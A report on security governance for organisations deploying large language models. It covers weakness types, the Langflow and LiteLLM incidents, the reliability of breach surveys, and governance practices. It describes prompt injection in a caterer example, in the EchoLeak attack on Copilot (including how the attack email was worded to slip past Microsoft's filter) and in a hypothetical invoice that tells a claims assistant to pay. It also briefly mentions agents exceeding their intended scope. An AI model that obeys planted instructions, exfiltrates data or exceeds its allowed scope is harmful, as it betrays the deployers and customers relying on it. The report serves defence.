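# Security governance for organisations adopting large language models, and why weaknesses are often found only after an attack

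## Parts of an LLM deployment and the ways its weaknesses come to light

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces new text in reply to the text it receives. Organisations use LLMs to answer customers, search documents, write software and carry out tasks in other computer systems. These uses introduce security weaknesses, some in the model and many more in the software around it. Security governance is how an organisation decides which of the resulting risks to accept, who may approve a system, who must check it, how soon someone must repair a fault, and who confirms the repair.

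Organisations often learn of a weakness from an attack, an accident or an outsider, when their own checks have missed it. There are four common explanations: nobody in the organisation had the job of looking for weaknesses, waiting for an attack can be a sensible use of money, a long period without incidents may persuade people that a system is safe, and LLM weaknesses may be hard to find and repair in advance. To judge between these, it helps to know what a deployment consists of and what happens to a weakness from its creation until it is gone.

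### One assistant and its components

An employee at a company that gives its staff an LLM assistant might ask it what delivery date the firm promised a customer. The application searches an index of the firm's documents and email, picks out a few passages that look relevant, and sends them to the model with the question and a standing set of instructions called the system prompt. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to send an email or change an order record. The application carries out any such request using whatever permissions the firm has given it.

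In this section, "the company" means the deployer, the organisation that uses an LLM in its own work or products. A supplier is anyone who provides part of the system, such as a model company, a software vendor or a volunteer who maintains a free code library. A component is any part of the system that someone can change separately from the rest.

| Component | What it does in the assistant | Who usually controls it |
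|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn incoming text into outgoing text | Model company |
| Serving software | Runs the model and answers requests over the network | Model company or cloud provider; the deployer, if it hosts the model itself |
| Code libraries | Do routine jobs, such as passing requests from the application to the model | Other suppliers, often open-source maintainers |
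| Application | Assembles the bundle, shows the answer, carries out tool requests | Software vendor or the deployer's own developers |
| System prompt | Tells the model what the assistant is for | Deployer, or the vendor of a finished product |
| Data connections | Give the assistant its email and documents | Deployer |
| Permissions | Set which records it can read and which actions it can take | Deployer |

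The right-hand column depends on how the deployer buys the system. Microsoft distinguishes a finished service, a platform on which customers build their own application, and rented infrastructure on which they run everything. Microsoft, which sells such services, advises customers to start with the finished service because it leaves them the least to secure. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes the customer of even a fully managed application responsible for data classification, usage policy and the application's configuration.

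CoSAI says every component should have exactly one accountable party, and gives the example of a chatbot that an attacker has manipulated into revealing personal data. The model company is accountable for how susceptible the model is to such manipulation and for documenting that susceptibility. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another, and the application developer for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot from reaching the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could access. Where nobody has assigned these responsibilities, CoSAI expects each party to blame another.

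A deployer can assign someone to a component without being able to see into it. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, note that deployers are accountable for a running system but typically know little about the choices made in developing the model. Much the same is true of code libraries, which rely on other libraries. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) traced 180 known flaws through the network of packages under LLM software. The average flaw touched 8.3 nodes directly, 142.1 at the next step and 237.8 at the step after that. A deployer can therefore run a flawed package that nobody in the company has heard of.

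### Three kinds of weakness

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. The assistant can have three kinds, and each needs a different repair.

**Ordinary software flaws** would be just as dangerous in a program without a model. Langflow, a popular tool for building LLM workflows, had a function that accepted text from anyone who could reach the server and ran it as code. Most publicly reported flaws are of this ordinary kind. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 reported vulnerabilities in 77 open-source LLM projects and found that 81.5% were of familiar types, such as letting a visitor open files outside the permitted folder. It counted the other 18.5% as specific to LLMs, but the largest group of these involved programs that load a model file without checking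 it for hidden code. Only 24 of the 529 came from trusting text that a model had generated.

**Wrong settings and excessive permissions** arise when the deployer sets up the software dangerously, even though the software works as its makers intended. For example, the assistant can read payroll files when it only needs orders, or a server meant for internal use accepts requests from the whole internet. Batzolis and colleagues add that an attacker can chain several permitted actions into a result that nobody authorised, and that access keys may keep working after a system has been retired. A supplier's update seldom fixes these problems, because only the deployer knows what the assistant should be allowed to do. Such mistakes are also largely missing from counts like the one by Wang and colleagues, who drew on public reports about software projects, because one firm's careless setting does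 not get a public report.

**Weaknesses in how the model treats text** are the new kind. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model reads so that it follows them instead of its operator's. For example, a caterer emails a firm next week's lunch menu, with a line in small grey type asking any AI assistant to end its reply with a fact about penguins. When an employee asks the assistant what is for lunch on Thursday, the application includes the menu in the text it sends to the model, and the model answers that there is lentil soup and that penguins cannot fly. The caterer did not have to break into any system, because the model receives the caterer's line in the same stream of text as the firm's own instructions, and nothing reliably marks which ones it should follow. For the same reason, suppliers can make prompt injection rarer but have no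 complete fix for it.

The security firm Aim Labs developed a similar attack, EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant of this type, with an instruction to fetch confidential files in place of the penguins. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot. When an employee later asks Copilot a business question, it retrieves the email along with private material, and the instructions cause it to put that material into the address of a link or image that leads to the attacker's server. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, the researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for such attacks.

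Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says that this sort of theft combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Only the exposure to the attacker's text works through the model. The deployer's data connections supply the private data, and the application's handling of links supplies the way out, so a defender can intervene in either place even if the model remains as easy to manipulate as before.

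### From mistake to repair

A weakness begins when a programmer writes a faulty line, a model company trains a model that follows instructions planted in its input, or a deployer grants a permission the system doesn't need. Someone later finds the weakness and reports it to whoever can fix it. The supplier releases a fix, and each deployer applies it to its own system. If the fault lies in the deployer's settings, the deployer can fix it without the supplier.

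The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can attack a deployment through a given weakness. It opens when the faulty component goes into service, even if nobody has discovered the weakness yet, and closes only when the deployer applies the fix, removes the component or cuts off access to it. Two companies with the same weakness can have very different windows, since one may have installed the component a year earlier or fixed it a year later.

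The history of the Langflow flaw described above is unusually well documented. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings on to suppliers, gives the dates in *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). It reported the flaw to Langflow on 18 July 2025, asked for news in September and for the fix in October, and warned in December that it would publish. On 9 January 2026, after 175 days, it published the flaw without a fix and could only advise users to restrict access to the product. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates the first known attack to 29 August 2026, more than seven months after publication. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reported over 360 attempts against decoy servers within days, by attackers looking for passwords and secret keys.

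It is unclear when the flaw was fixed. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports finding no notice from Langflow that named the flaw and no official listing of a fixed version, though Langflow tightened the relevant code on 1 September 2026. Holm Security recommended version 1.12.0 or later. Eight weeks later, IBM, Langflow's supplier, announced four more flaws. Cornelißen (2026), summarising the notice in *Langflow*, reported that it covered every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that only 1.13.0 was safe. A deployer who had promptly followed the September advice had therefore been exposed to these other flaws all along.

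With a hosted product, the vendor applies the fix and the deployer has no update to install. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The public learned of it in June, when Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything, as SecurityWeek reported. This spared customers the work of updating, but because they did not know about the flaw, they could not choose to disconnect their email during the roughly four months before the fix.

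Two public lists help people track vulnerabilities. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a unique number for one publicly known vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-0768 for the Langflow flaw. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an authorised body such as a software vendor, open-source project or research group reserves the number and later publishes a record with a description and at least one public reference. The vulnerability usually also gets a severity score from 0 to 10, and the Langflow flaw scored 9.8. Flaws in hosted services can have CVE numbers too. GCVE (2025) lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711, with no known exploitation, meaning that no one is known to have used it in an attack.

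CISA itself keeps the second list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. A vulnerability is listed only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone has attacked through it, and a clear remedy. A failed attack on a decoy server counts as evidence, but a researcher's demonstration does not. The separate list is used for triage, because attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities. *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 CISA order that required federal agencies to repair listed flaws, put the share that attackers had ever used at under 4%. In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced that scheme with one that considers four factors: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, how exposed the machine is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do.

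CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws now regularly includes LLM software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that September's additions included LiteLLM, a library through which one program can call many companies' models. But the catalogue can lag behind attacks. *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), from the security firm CrowdSec, reported attacks on another Langflow flaw from 19 August. The catalogue of 27 August had six other Langflow entries but did not include that flaw. A company that repairs only what CISA lists therefore leaves flaws open until after attackers have used them against someone else. The catalogue also does not cover excessive permissions, so a company has to find those itself.

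### Who notices, and when

A deployer can find a weakness through its own testing, including red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. It can also read about one in a supplier's notice, like IBM's in October. Outside researchers find weaknesses too. Of the 529 vulnerabilities in open-source LLM software that Wang and colleagues studied, 348 came from huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws.

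Some attacks are discovered only by accident. On 24 March 2026 attackers put a poisoned version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public store of Python packages. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes how the company found it. A code editor plugin had pulled in LiteLLM without anyone asking for it. The program hidden in the package was meant to steal passwords and keys, but a bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated the crash, and FutureSearch alerted PyPI the same day. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, says the package was available for a few hours. InfoQ (2026) reported AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that the theft would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the attackers' mistake. Willison also thinks the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security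 scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own code.

The last way a deployer can discover a weakness is by being attacked itself, but even then it does not always notice. Holm Security points out that the Langflow thefts crash nothing and lock no files, so the server's owner may notice nothing until use of the stolen keys runs up a bill.

Proactive security means finding and reducing weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them. Reactive security means choosing or changing defences in response to observed attacks. The distinction depends on timing and has little to do with who found the weakness. A company that took its Langflow server off the internet in January 2026 because of the published warning acted proactively, although outsiders had found the weakness. A company that did so in September, after reading about the attacks, acted reactively, even if no one had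 attacked its own server.

"Found late" can describe three different delays. Discovery is late when nobody knows about a flaw in a running system. Reporting is late when somebody knows but the people who could protect themselves do not, as with Langflow's users between July 2025 and January 2026. Repair is late when a fix exists, or the deployer could make one alone, but the system is unchanged. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned in May of attacks through a flaw that Langflow had fixed the previous December. Wang and colleagues also found that 45.6% of the 63,243 LLM services they could reach over the internet had at least one publicly known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. The owners of those services could have looked the flaws up. The scan covered only services that happened to be reachable, so the figure is not an estimate for companies in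 general.

The explanations for lateness conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different delays. Missing governance most naturally explains slow repair and warnings that reach no specific person. The case for waiting is about how much to spend on finding and fixing weaknesses before there is any sign of an attacker. False reassurance from a year without apparent attacks mainly delays discovery, because people who feel safe stop looking. The difficulty of LLM weaknesses also delays discovery, and it delays repair in the case of prompt injection, which may have no complete fix. Evidence that companies are slow to install updates therefore does very little to show whether anyone could have found the flaws sooner.

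## How often organisations find out late, and how far the surveys can be trusted

The Langflow and LiteLLM cases show that an organisation can learn of a weakness from an attack or by accident, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Measuring that directly would mean listing the weaknesses in many LLM deployments and recording whether the deployer, an outside researcher or an attacker found each one first, which nobody appears to have done. The available figures come from investigators whom victims call in after a break-in, or from surveys in which managers describe their own firms.

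### Who notices a break-in

The best figures on break-ins are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant, a Google company, investigates intrusions for the victims, and these figures cover the targeted attacks it worked on during 2025. In 52% of cases the victim found the first evidence itself. In 34% an outsider, such as the police or another company, told the victim, and in 14% the attacker did. In 2024 victims found the first evidence in 43% of cases, and outsiders told them in another 43%. The share of victims who first heard of the intrusion from an outsider or the attacker therefore fell from 57% in 2024 to 48% in 2025.

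Attackers who announce themselves usually want money. In ransomware cases, where attackers typically lock the victim's files and demand payment, victims first learned of the attack from the attacker 44% of the time and noticed it themselves 41% of the time.

Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects it. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. SecurityWeek reports that the median had fallen from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, so the recent rise is small by comparison. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired by foreign companies under false identities. The median for each of those groups was 122 days. An article on longform.social adds that the median was 25 days when an outsider reported the intrusion and nine when the victim found it. The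 difference may arise because outsiders report the better-hidden intrusions, which the victims had missed, rather than because outsiders are slow.

When an intruder stays hidden for long enough, the victim may never learn which weakness let them in. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a network, intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time such a victim investigates, the record of the original break-in has gone. If the attacker came in through an LLM application, nobody will be able to count the case as an LLM-related breach.

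These figures cover how organisations notice intrusions, not how they find weaknesses. The 52% that detected the intruder themselves had already been attacked. The "detected internally" category is also broad. Under Mandiant's method, it would include FutureSearch's accidental discovery of the poisoned LiteLLM package, which no security check had caught.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) includes one Mandiant figure that does concern weaknesses. It puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means that attackers were, on average, using these flaws a week before a fix came out. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, which are a small minority of the known ones.

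Mandiant's headline figures do not separate LLM systems from other systems. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, writes that the company does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. A separate count would be difficult, as one case from that year shows. A password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT used an AI command-line tool on the victim's own computer to search for access keys. The attacker did not get in through the AI tool, so people could reasonably disagree about whether to call it an AI incident. The data also stop in December 2025, before the LiteLLM poisoning and the Langflow attacks of 2026.

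### Whether organisations check before they deploy

Surveys are more relevant to LLM systems, but they rely on what managers say. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) included chief executives and heads of security, at employers ranging from under 1,000 staff to over 100,000. The survey found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so once. About a third had no process.

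A single review of an LLM assistant is of limited use, because the model company can replace the model and the deployer can connect a new mailbox the following week. About 60% of the organisations had no repeated checks. The remaining 40% is hard to interpret, because a firm that sends its suppliers a questionnaire and a firm that hires people to attack the system can both truthfully report repeated checks.

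The most widely repeated figures on AI governance come from IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* study. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM funds, analyses and publishes the study. The latest edition covers 602 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries, all of which had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The table combines figures from Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a careful reading of the latest edition, with figures from IBM's announcement of the previous one, *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

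| Answer given by breached organisations | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Had a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |
| of which: no policy at all | 41% | 35% |
| of which: policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| Required approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
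| Regularly audited for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Tested AI systems by attacking them | 22% | 25% |
| Coordinated governance and security teams | not asked | 19% |

"Access controls" here means measures such as limiting each employee to the data their job requires and asking for a second proof of identity at login.

These percentages need careful interpretation. Although the figure rose from 63% to 68%, fewer firms than before had no policy at all and more were writing one, so the rise is not clear evidence of neglect. Each edition also draws a new sample, so the figures do not track the same firms over time. The 19% comes from a question that allowed several answers, and Emerging Europe points out that leaving this one blank does not prove that a firm kept its two teams apart.

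Uncertainty about which organisations each percentage covers may be a bigger problem. In 2025 IBM described the 34% that audited for unapproved AI as a share of the organisations with a governance policy. Only 37% had one, so roughly 13% of the whole sample ran such audits. Accounts of the 2026 edition, such as Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), present the 38% that required approval as a share of all organisations. If that figure also covers only firms with a finished policy, about 12% of all breached firms required approval.

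The World Economic Forum and IBM also seem to disagree about whether governance is improving. In the Forum's survey the share of organisations that assess AI tools rose sharply, but in IBM's study most governance measures became less common. Both could be right, because the Forum asked about a security assessment, whereas IBM asked about policies, approvals and audits, and only surveyed firms that had just had a breach. Testing by attack, the item in IBM's list most like a security assessment, also became more common.

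Two more surveys cover firms whether or not they had a breach. BSI, the British standards body, polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors. Its *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and 38% had an AI governance programme. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents. The figure was 29% in BSI's 2025 research, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*. As in IBM's study, nothing indicates that the same firms answered in both years, but the 18-point rise does suggest that such processes are spreading.

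IBM commissioned the other survey, which covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year. Of those, 40% said their organisation had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response. So about a third of all the organisations (80% × 40% = 32%) reported changing their governance after an incident. This is direct evidence of reactive governance, but not of reactive security, because an "AI-related incident" need not involve an attacker.

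The surveys' results differ widely because they count different things. Four in five large employers reported an AI incident serious enough for the board, but only one in five firms known to have suffered a breach had an AI incident at all. The second figure comes from IBM's breach study, which counts attacks on AI models and applications. The other surveys count much more, which can include a chatbot giving a wrong answer. Even IBM's narrower category covers attacks on any kind of AI model, not only LLMs. The most common types of incident in IBM's study, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and break-ins through connected applications, interfaces and plug-ins, which is consistent with LLM deployments being mostly ordinary software.

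### The comparison that IBM's study lacks

The most quoted of these figures is that 92% of firms with an AI breach lacked proper access controls. On its own, this doesn't show that missing controls lead to breaches, because it leaves out firms that had no AI breach. If 92% of those firms also lacked the controls, then having them would make no visible difference, and the figure would show only that few firms have them.

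An odds ratio measures how strongly missing controls are associated with AI breaches. Among firms with an AI breach, 92 lacked controls for every 8 that had them, so the odds of lacking controls were 92 ÷ 8 = 11.5. The odds ratio is 11.5 divided by the odds of lacking controls among firms without an AI breach. A ratio of 1 means missing controls and breaches are unrelated, and a higher ratio means they tend to occur together.

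| Share of firms without an AI breach that also lacked controls | Odds in that group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 0.6 |
| 92% | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 11.5 |

The same 92% is therefore consistent with almost no connection, a very strong one, or even a slight tendency for firms with controls to report more breaches, depending on a share that IBM's headline leaves out.

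IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of all the breached organisations used access controls on AI models and data, which leaves 60% without. Of 1,000 such firms, about 210 would have had an AI breach, and 193 of those would have lacked controls. Since 600 of the 1,000 would have lacked controls, the other 407 must be among the 790 firms whose breach did not involve AI. That is 52% of the 790, and the odds ratio is about 11, close to the bottom row of the table.

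This is a better argument for access controls than the 92% alone, but it is fragile. The calculation treats "lacked proper AI access controls" and "did not use access controls" as the same answer, and they may not be. If half of the 400 firms that had some controls had poor ones, 800 firms would have lacked proper controls, and the odds ratio would fall to about 3.5. The ratio also depends on very few firms. Of the roughly 126 organisations with an AI breach, about ten had proper controls, and in the 2025 edition the number was about two. If five of the ten had answered differently, the ratio would have roughly doubled.

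Hindsight may also account for some of the 92%. Staff at a firm whose AI application has just been breached have good reason to conclude that it lacked proper access controls, which they would not have had if nobody had attacked the same controls. A better sample would not remove this problem unless someone assessed the controls beforehand.

The comparison firms are also unusual, because each is in the study only as a result of some other breach. If firms with poor general security also tend to have poor AI controls, firms that have never had a breach would have better AI controls than this group, and the true connection would be stronger than the calculation suggests. The study contains no unbreached firms, so it cannot show what makes a breach more likely. IBM nevertheless wrote in 2025 that "Ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached", which may well be true, but IBM had not tested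 it. Researchers studying ordinary data security have compared hospitals with and without breaches, and the same could be done for AI.

IBM has a reason to favour this reading, because it sells the kinds of identity, encryption and security automation products that come out well in the study. For example, it says that AI and automation in security save an average of $1.93 million per breach, which is the difference in average cost between firms that used such tools extensively and firms that used none. As Emerging Europe notes, the study does not account for the possibility that well-run firms both buy the tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons. BSI has a similar interest, since it sells certification and training. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they are a reason to trust the answers to simple questions, such as whether a firm has a policy, more than the advice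 that comes with them.

The Ponemon Institute says it chose organisations by judgement, not at random, so a margin of error cannot be calculated. It believes the sample leans towards firms with more mature security programmes, so the true share of breached firms without a finished policy may be higher than 68%. Emerging Europe considers this more likely than not but warns against treating 68% as a minimum, because nobody checked whether the firms that declined to take part were different.

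Some of the caveats disappear when other people repeat the figures. Mills writes that 21% of organisations had a breach involving an AI model or application, without mentioning that every organisation in the study had been breached. The headline of IBM's own 2025 announcement also omits this. A reader could easily conclude that one company in five has had its AI systems broken into, but the study gives no estimate for companies in general.

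### Incidents that nobody notices

Every figure so far depends on someone having noticed a breach. In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of the organisations reported an AI breach and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. All of them had recently investigated a breach of some kind, so they had more reason than most to look. Even if everyone who answered "no" was right, the true share could have been between 13% and 21%. The rise in the reported share to 21% in the 2026 edition is hard to interpret for the same reason. Attackers may have become more active, or firms may have had more AI systems to attack or become better at noticing breaches.

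Mandiant's numbers have the same gap. An intrusion that nobody discovers has no recorded dwell time or first detector, so it is missing from both statistics. If another 50 intrusions went undiscovered for every 100 that came to light, victims would have noticed 52 out of 150, or 35%, instead of 52%. The 50 is hypothetical, and no one knows the real number. The numbers are also biased in the other direction, because a firm that spots and removes an intruder early has little need to hire Mandiant.

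The effect on comparisons between firms can be worse, because the firms with good controls are often the ones that can detect intrusions. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 firms restrict access to their AI systems and log who uses them, and another 1,000 do neither. Attackers get into 100 of the first group and 200 of the second. If the first group detects 80% of the intrusions and the second 40%, each reports 80. A survey would show no benefit from the controls, although they had halved the number of break-ins. The rise in BSI's figures for incident processes could have a similar effect, since a firm that starts to log AI failures will have more of them to report.

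This bias and the hindsight problem have opposite effects. Unnoticed incidents make careless firms look safer than they are, whereas hindsight makes the controls of breached firms look worse. The surveys don't show which effect is larger, so correcting for only one would be a mistake.

### How much of the premise holds

There is good evidence that organisations often find out late about intrusions in general. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, someone else told the victim, and even a victim that notices within nine days may have lost its data on the first day. The figure comes from Mandiant's own investigations rather than managers' opinions, and correcting for its biases would probably still leave more than a negligible share. Whether the share is higher or lower for LLM systems is unknown. The Langflow thefts suggest it may be higher, because a server's owner can easily miss them, but that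 is a guess based on one kind of attack.

Many organisations probably deploy AI without much checking. The share varies with the question asked, but about a third of the Forum's respondents said they had no security assessment, and managers have little motive to make their own firms sound worse than they are.

The evidence does not support the stronger claim that weaknesses usually come to light only through an attack. Flaws in published software usually come to light in other ways. Attackers have used few of the known ones, and outside researchers reported most of those that Wang and colleagues studied. There is hardly any evidence either way about a deployer's own mistakes, such as letting an assistant read the payroll. Penetration testers, whom firms pay to attack their systems, find such mistakes before an attacker does, but only at firms that hire them.

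Deployers often depend on somebody else to tell them about a weakness or a break-in, and many have no regular check of their own that could have found it sooner. This is therefore what needs explaining, and it is narrower than the claim that weaknesses are often found only after an attack.

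## The view that missing governance is the cause

Many security consultants, standards bodies and security managers attribute this lack of checks to nobody having the job. On this view, people inside the organisation could have found most of the weaknesses that attacks reveal, but the organisation had not given anyone all three things the job requires: the duty to look, the information to know where to look and the authority to act on the result.

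The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026), written to promote a guide by the incident-response firm Sygnia, is a typical version of this view. In its account, AI tools enter a company through plug-ins, suppliers' products, internal experiments and employees' workarounds as well as approved platforms. Managers want speed, so security reviews and supplier checks come second, and the security team deals with the consequences later. Sygnia benefits when readers feel unprepared, but the argument is still worth considering.

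### Three premises

1. Nobody can deliberately test a system that they don't know the organisation has.
2. Nobody fixes a fault that is nobody's job to fix.
3. A team that gets credit for launching a system will not hold up its own launch.

If these are true, an organisation that leaves the jobs unassigned will keep its weaknesses until an outsider or an attacker finds them.

The first premise is close to a truism, but it matters because many organisations have no list of their AI systems. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* (2026) reports a survey in which almost half had no central view of them. Attackers do not need such a list because they can scan the internet for LLM services, as Wang and colleagues did. A company can also scan its own network, which will find a forgotten server but may miss a plug-in that sends customer files to a third party's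 model.

The second premise has more exceptions. A conscientious engineer may fix a fault unasked, and Microsoft repaired EchoLeak without its customers doing anything. But when Zero Day Initiative published the unrepaired Langflow flaw in January 2026, a company running Langflow needed someone to read the notice, know that the company used the software, find the server and have permission to take it offline. Those could easily be four different people, all good at their jobs, and the server would stay online if any one of them did not pass the message on.

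The third premise is about incentives. Suppose a security review would delay a launch by a month, at a cost of £50,000, and would remove a 5% chance of a £2 million breach. The company should do the review, because it would avoid an expected loss of £100,000. But the team launching the system bears the whole cost of the delay in its own targets, while most of the cost of a breach would fall on other departments. If the team would bear a tenth of the cost of a breach, the review costs it £50,000 and saves it £10,000. It will want to skip the review even if everyone on it fully understands the risk. Training will therefore not help much, and someone outside the team needs the power to delay the launch until the review is done.

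Some evidence suggests that people feel this kind of pressure. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The interviewees had serious concerns about using LLMs in their own work but were keen to adopt them anyway, and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives. They attributed the tools' limitations more to their own centres' lack of readiness than to the models. The interviewees may not be typical, because all 25 had used LLMs before and the researchers found ten of them through their own contacts. Still, if security staff feel unable to delay adoption, a sales or claims department probably finds it harder.

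The argument has two weak points. First, governance cannot give a company information that nobody has shared. However well Langflow's users ran their security, they could not have read about the flaw before it was published, although they could have kept the server off the public internet. Second, the explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. After any breach, an investigator can name a duty that nobody had and conclude that governance was missing. For the view to explain breaches, its proponents need to specify in advance which practice would catch which weakness, and when.

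### The practices, applied to a claims assistant

An imaginary insurer uses an LLM assistant for claims. The assistant reads the letters, photographs and repair invoices customers send, summarises each claim and recommends to a human claims handler how much to pay. It pays claims under £500 by itself. The insurer's own developers wrote the application, using a model they rent from a model company and a few dozen open-source libraries.

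The first step is an inventory of every model, library, data connection and permission, with version numbers. It has to include libraries that other software installs, because LiteLLM got onto FutureSearch's machine that way. A good test is how long the insurer would take to find out whether it runs LiteLLM, and which version. The poisoned version was available for only a few hours, so an answer a week later would have come long after the thieves had the passwords. Bought-in products are a particular problem because it is not always easy to tell which of them contain AI, as Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

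Each system in the inventory then needs a risk owner, a named person who answers for it. For the claims assistant, this might be the head of claims. The owner must have the authority to pay for repairs, refuse a release and switch the assistant off, because otherwise they would be held responsible for risks they cannot control.

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they could reach it and what they would gain, ideally before anyone writes code. The insurer's team might start by noting that anyone who makes a claim can submit text that the model will read, and that the model can trigger a payment. A dishonest claimant could therefore submit an invoice containing hidden instructions to pay. The team writes down each such attack and decides what to do about it.

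Often the best answer is to remove a permission. The assistant can work with access to one claim at a time, and it does not need to change customers' bank details. The £500 limit should be in the payment system, because a limit in the system prompt is only text, and text in an invoice might override it. Limits like these also reduce the damage from undiscovered weaknesses, so they partly answer the objection about Langflow.

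Before release, a reviewer from outside the project checks that the agreed limits are in place, and a red team tries to get around them. Batzolis and colleagues treat red teaming as a separate stage from ordinary evaluation because it measures how well a model resists attack rather than how capable it is. An assistant that assesses 98% of honest claims correctly may still obey instructions in a dishonest invoice. If the testers find a serious weakness, release is delayed until the developers fix it or the owner signs a statement accepting the risk until a fixed date.

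Once the assistant is running, the insurer needs to log which documents went into the model, which actions the model requested and what the application then did, and someone has to read the log. Logging and review matter more as companies give work to agents, LLM programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, writes that monitoring and controls were lacking in all of this year's documented cases of agents exceeding their intended scope. She quotes Zack Korman, head of the AI security firm Embroidery, who asked companies whether they would notice if a coding agent left running by a developer started hacking another firm.

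New weaknesses will keep turning up, so the insurer sets repair deadlines, with shorter ones for more dangerous faults. Each deadline should run from when the supplier's notice arrives, because otherwise a team that reads its notices late can still meet every deadline. Someone also has to report missed deadlines to a manager who can move developers off other work. Deciding how short the deadlines should be is harder, since a hurried update has risks of its own.

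The insurer also rehearses an incident. A manager announces that the assistant has paid forty false claims since Friday, and the staff work out how they would respond. They check whether anyone on duty knows how to switch the assistant off, whether the handlers can process claims without it, who replaces the access keys, and who has the model company's emergency number. Megas and colleagues include suppliers in this planning, which is sensible when the insurer cannot inspect the model.

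Finally, the insurer repeats the relevant checks whenever the model version, the system prompt, a data connection or a permission changes. This is probably the easiest practice to neglect, because a small change does not feel like a launch. Batzolis and colleagues point out that updates often spread automatically without anyone reviewing them, so the insurer also needs a way to learn that its model company has replaced the model.

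### What the main frameworks ask for

Several public frameworks set out these practices, and all of those below are voluntary, although a customer can insist on one in a contract.

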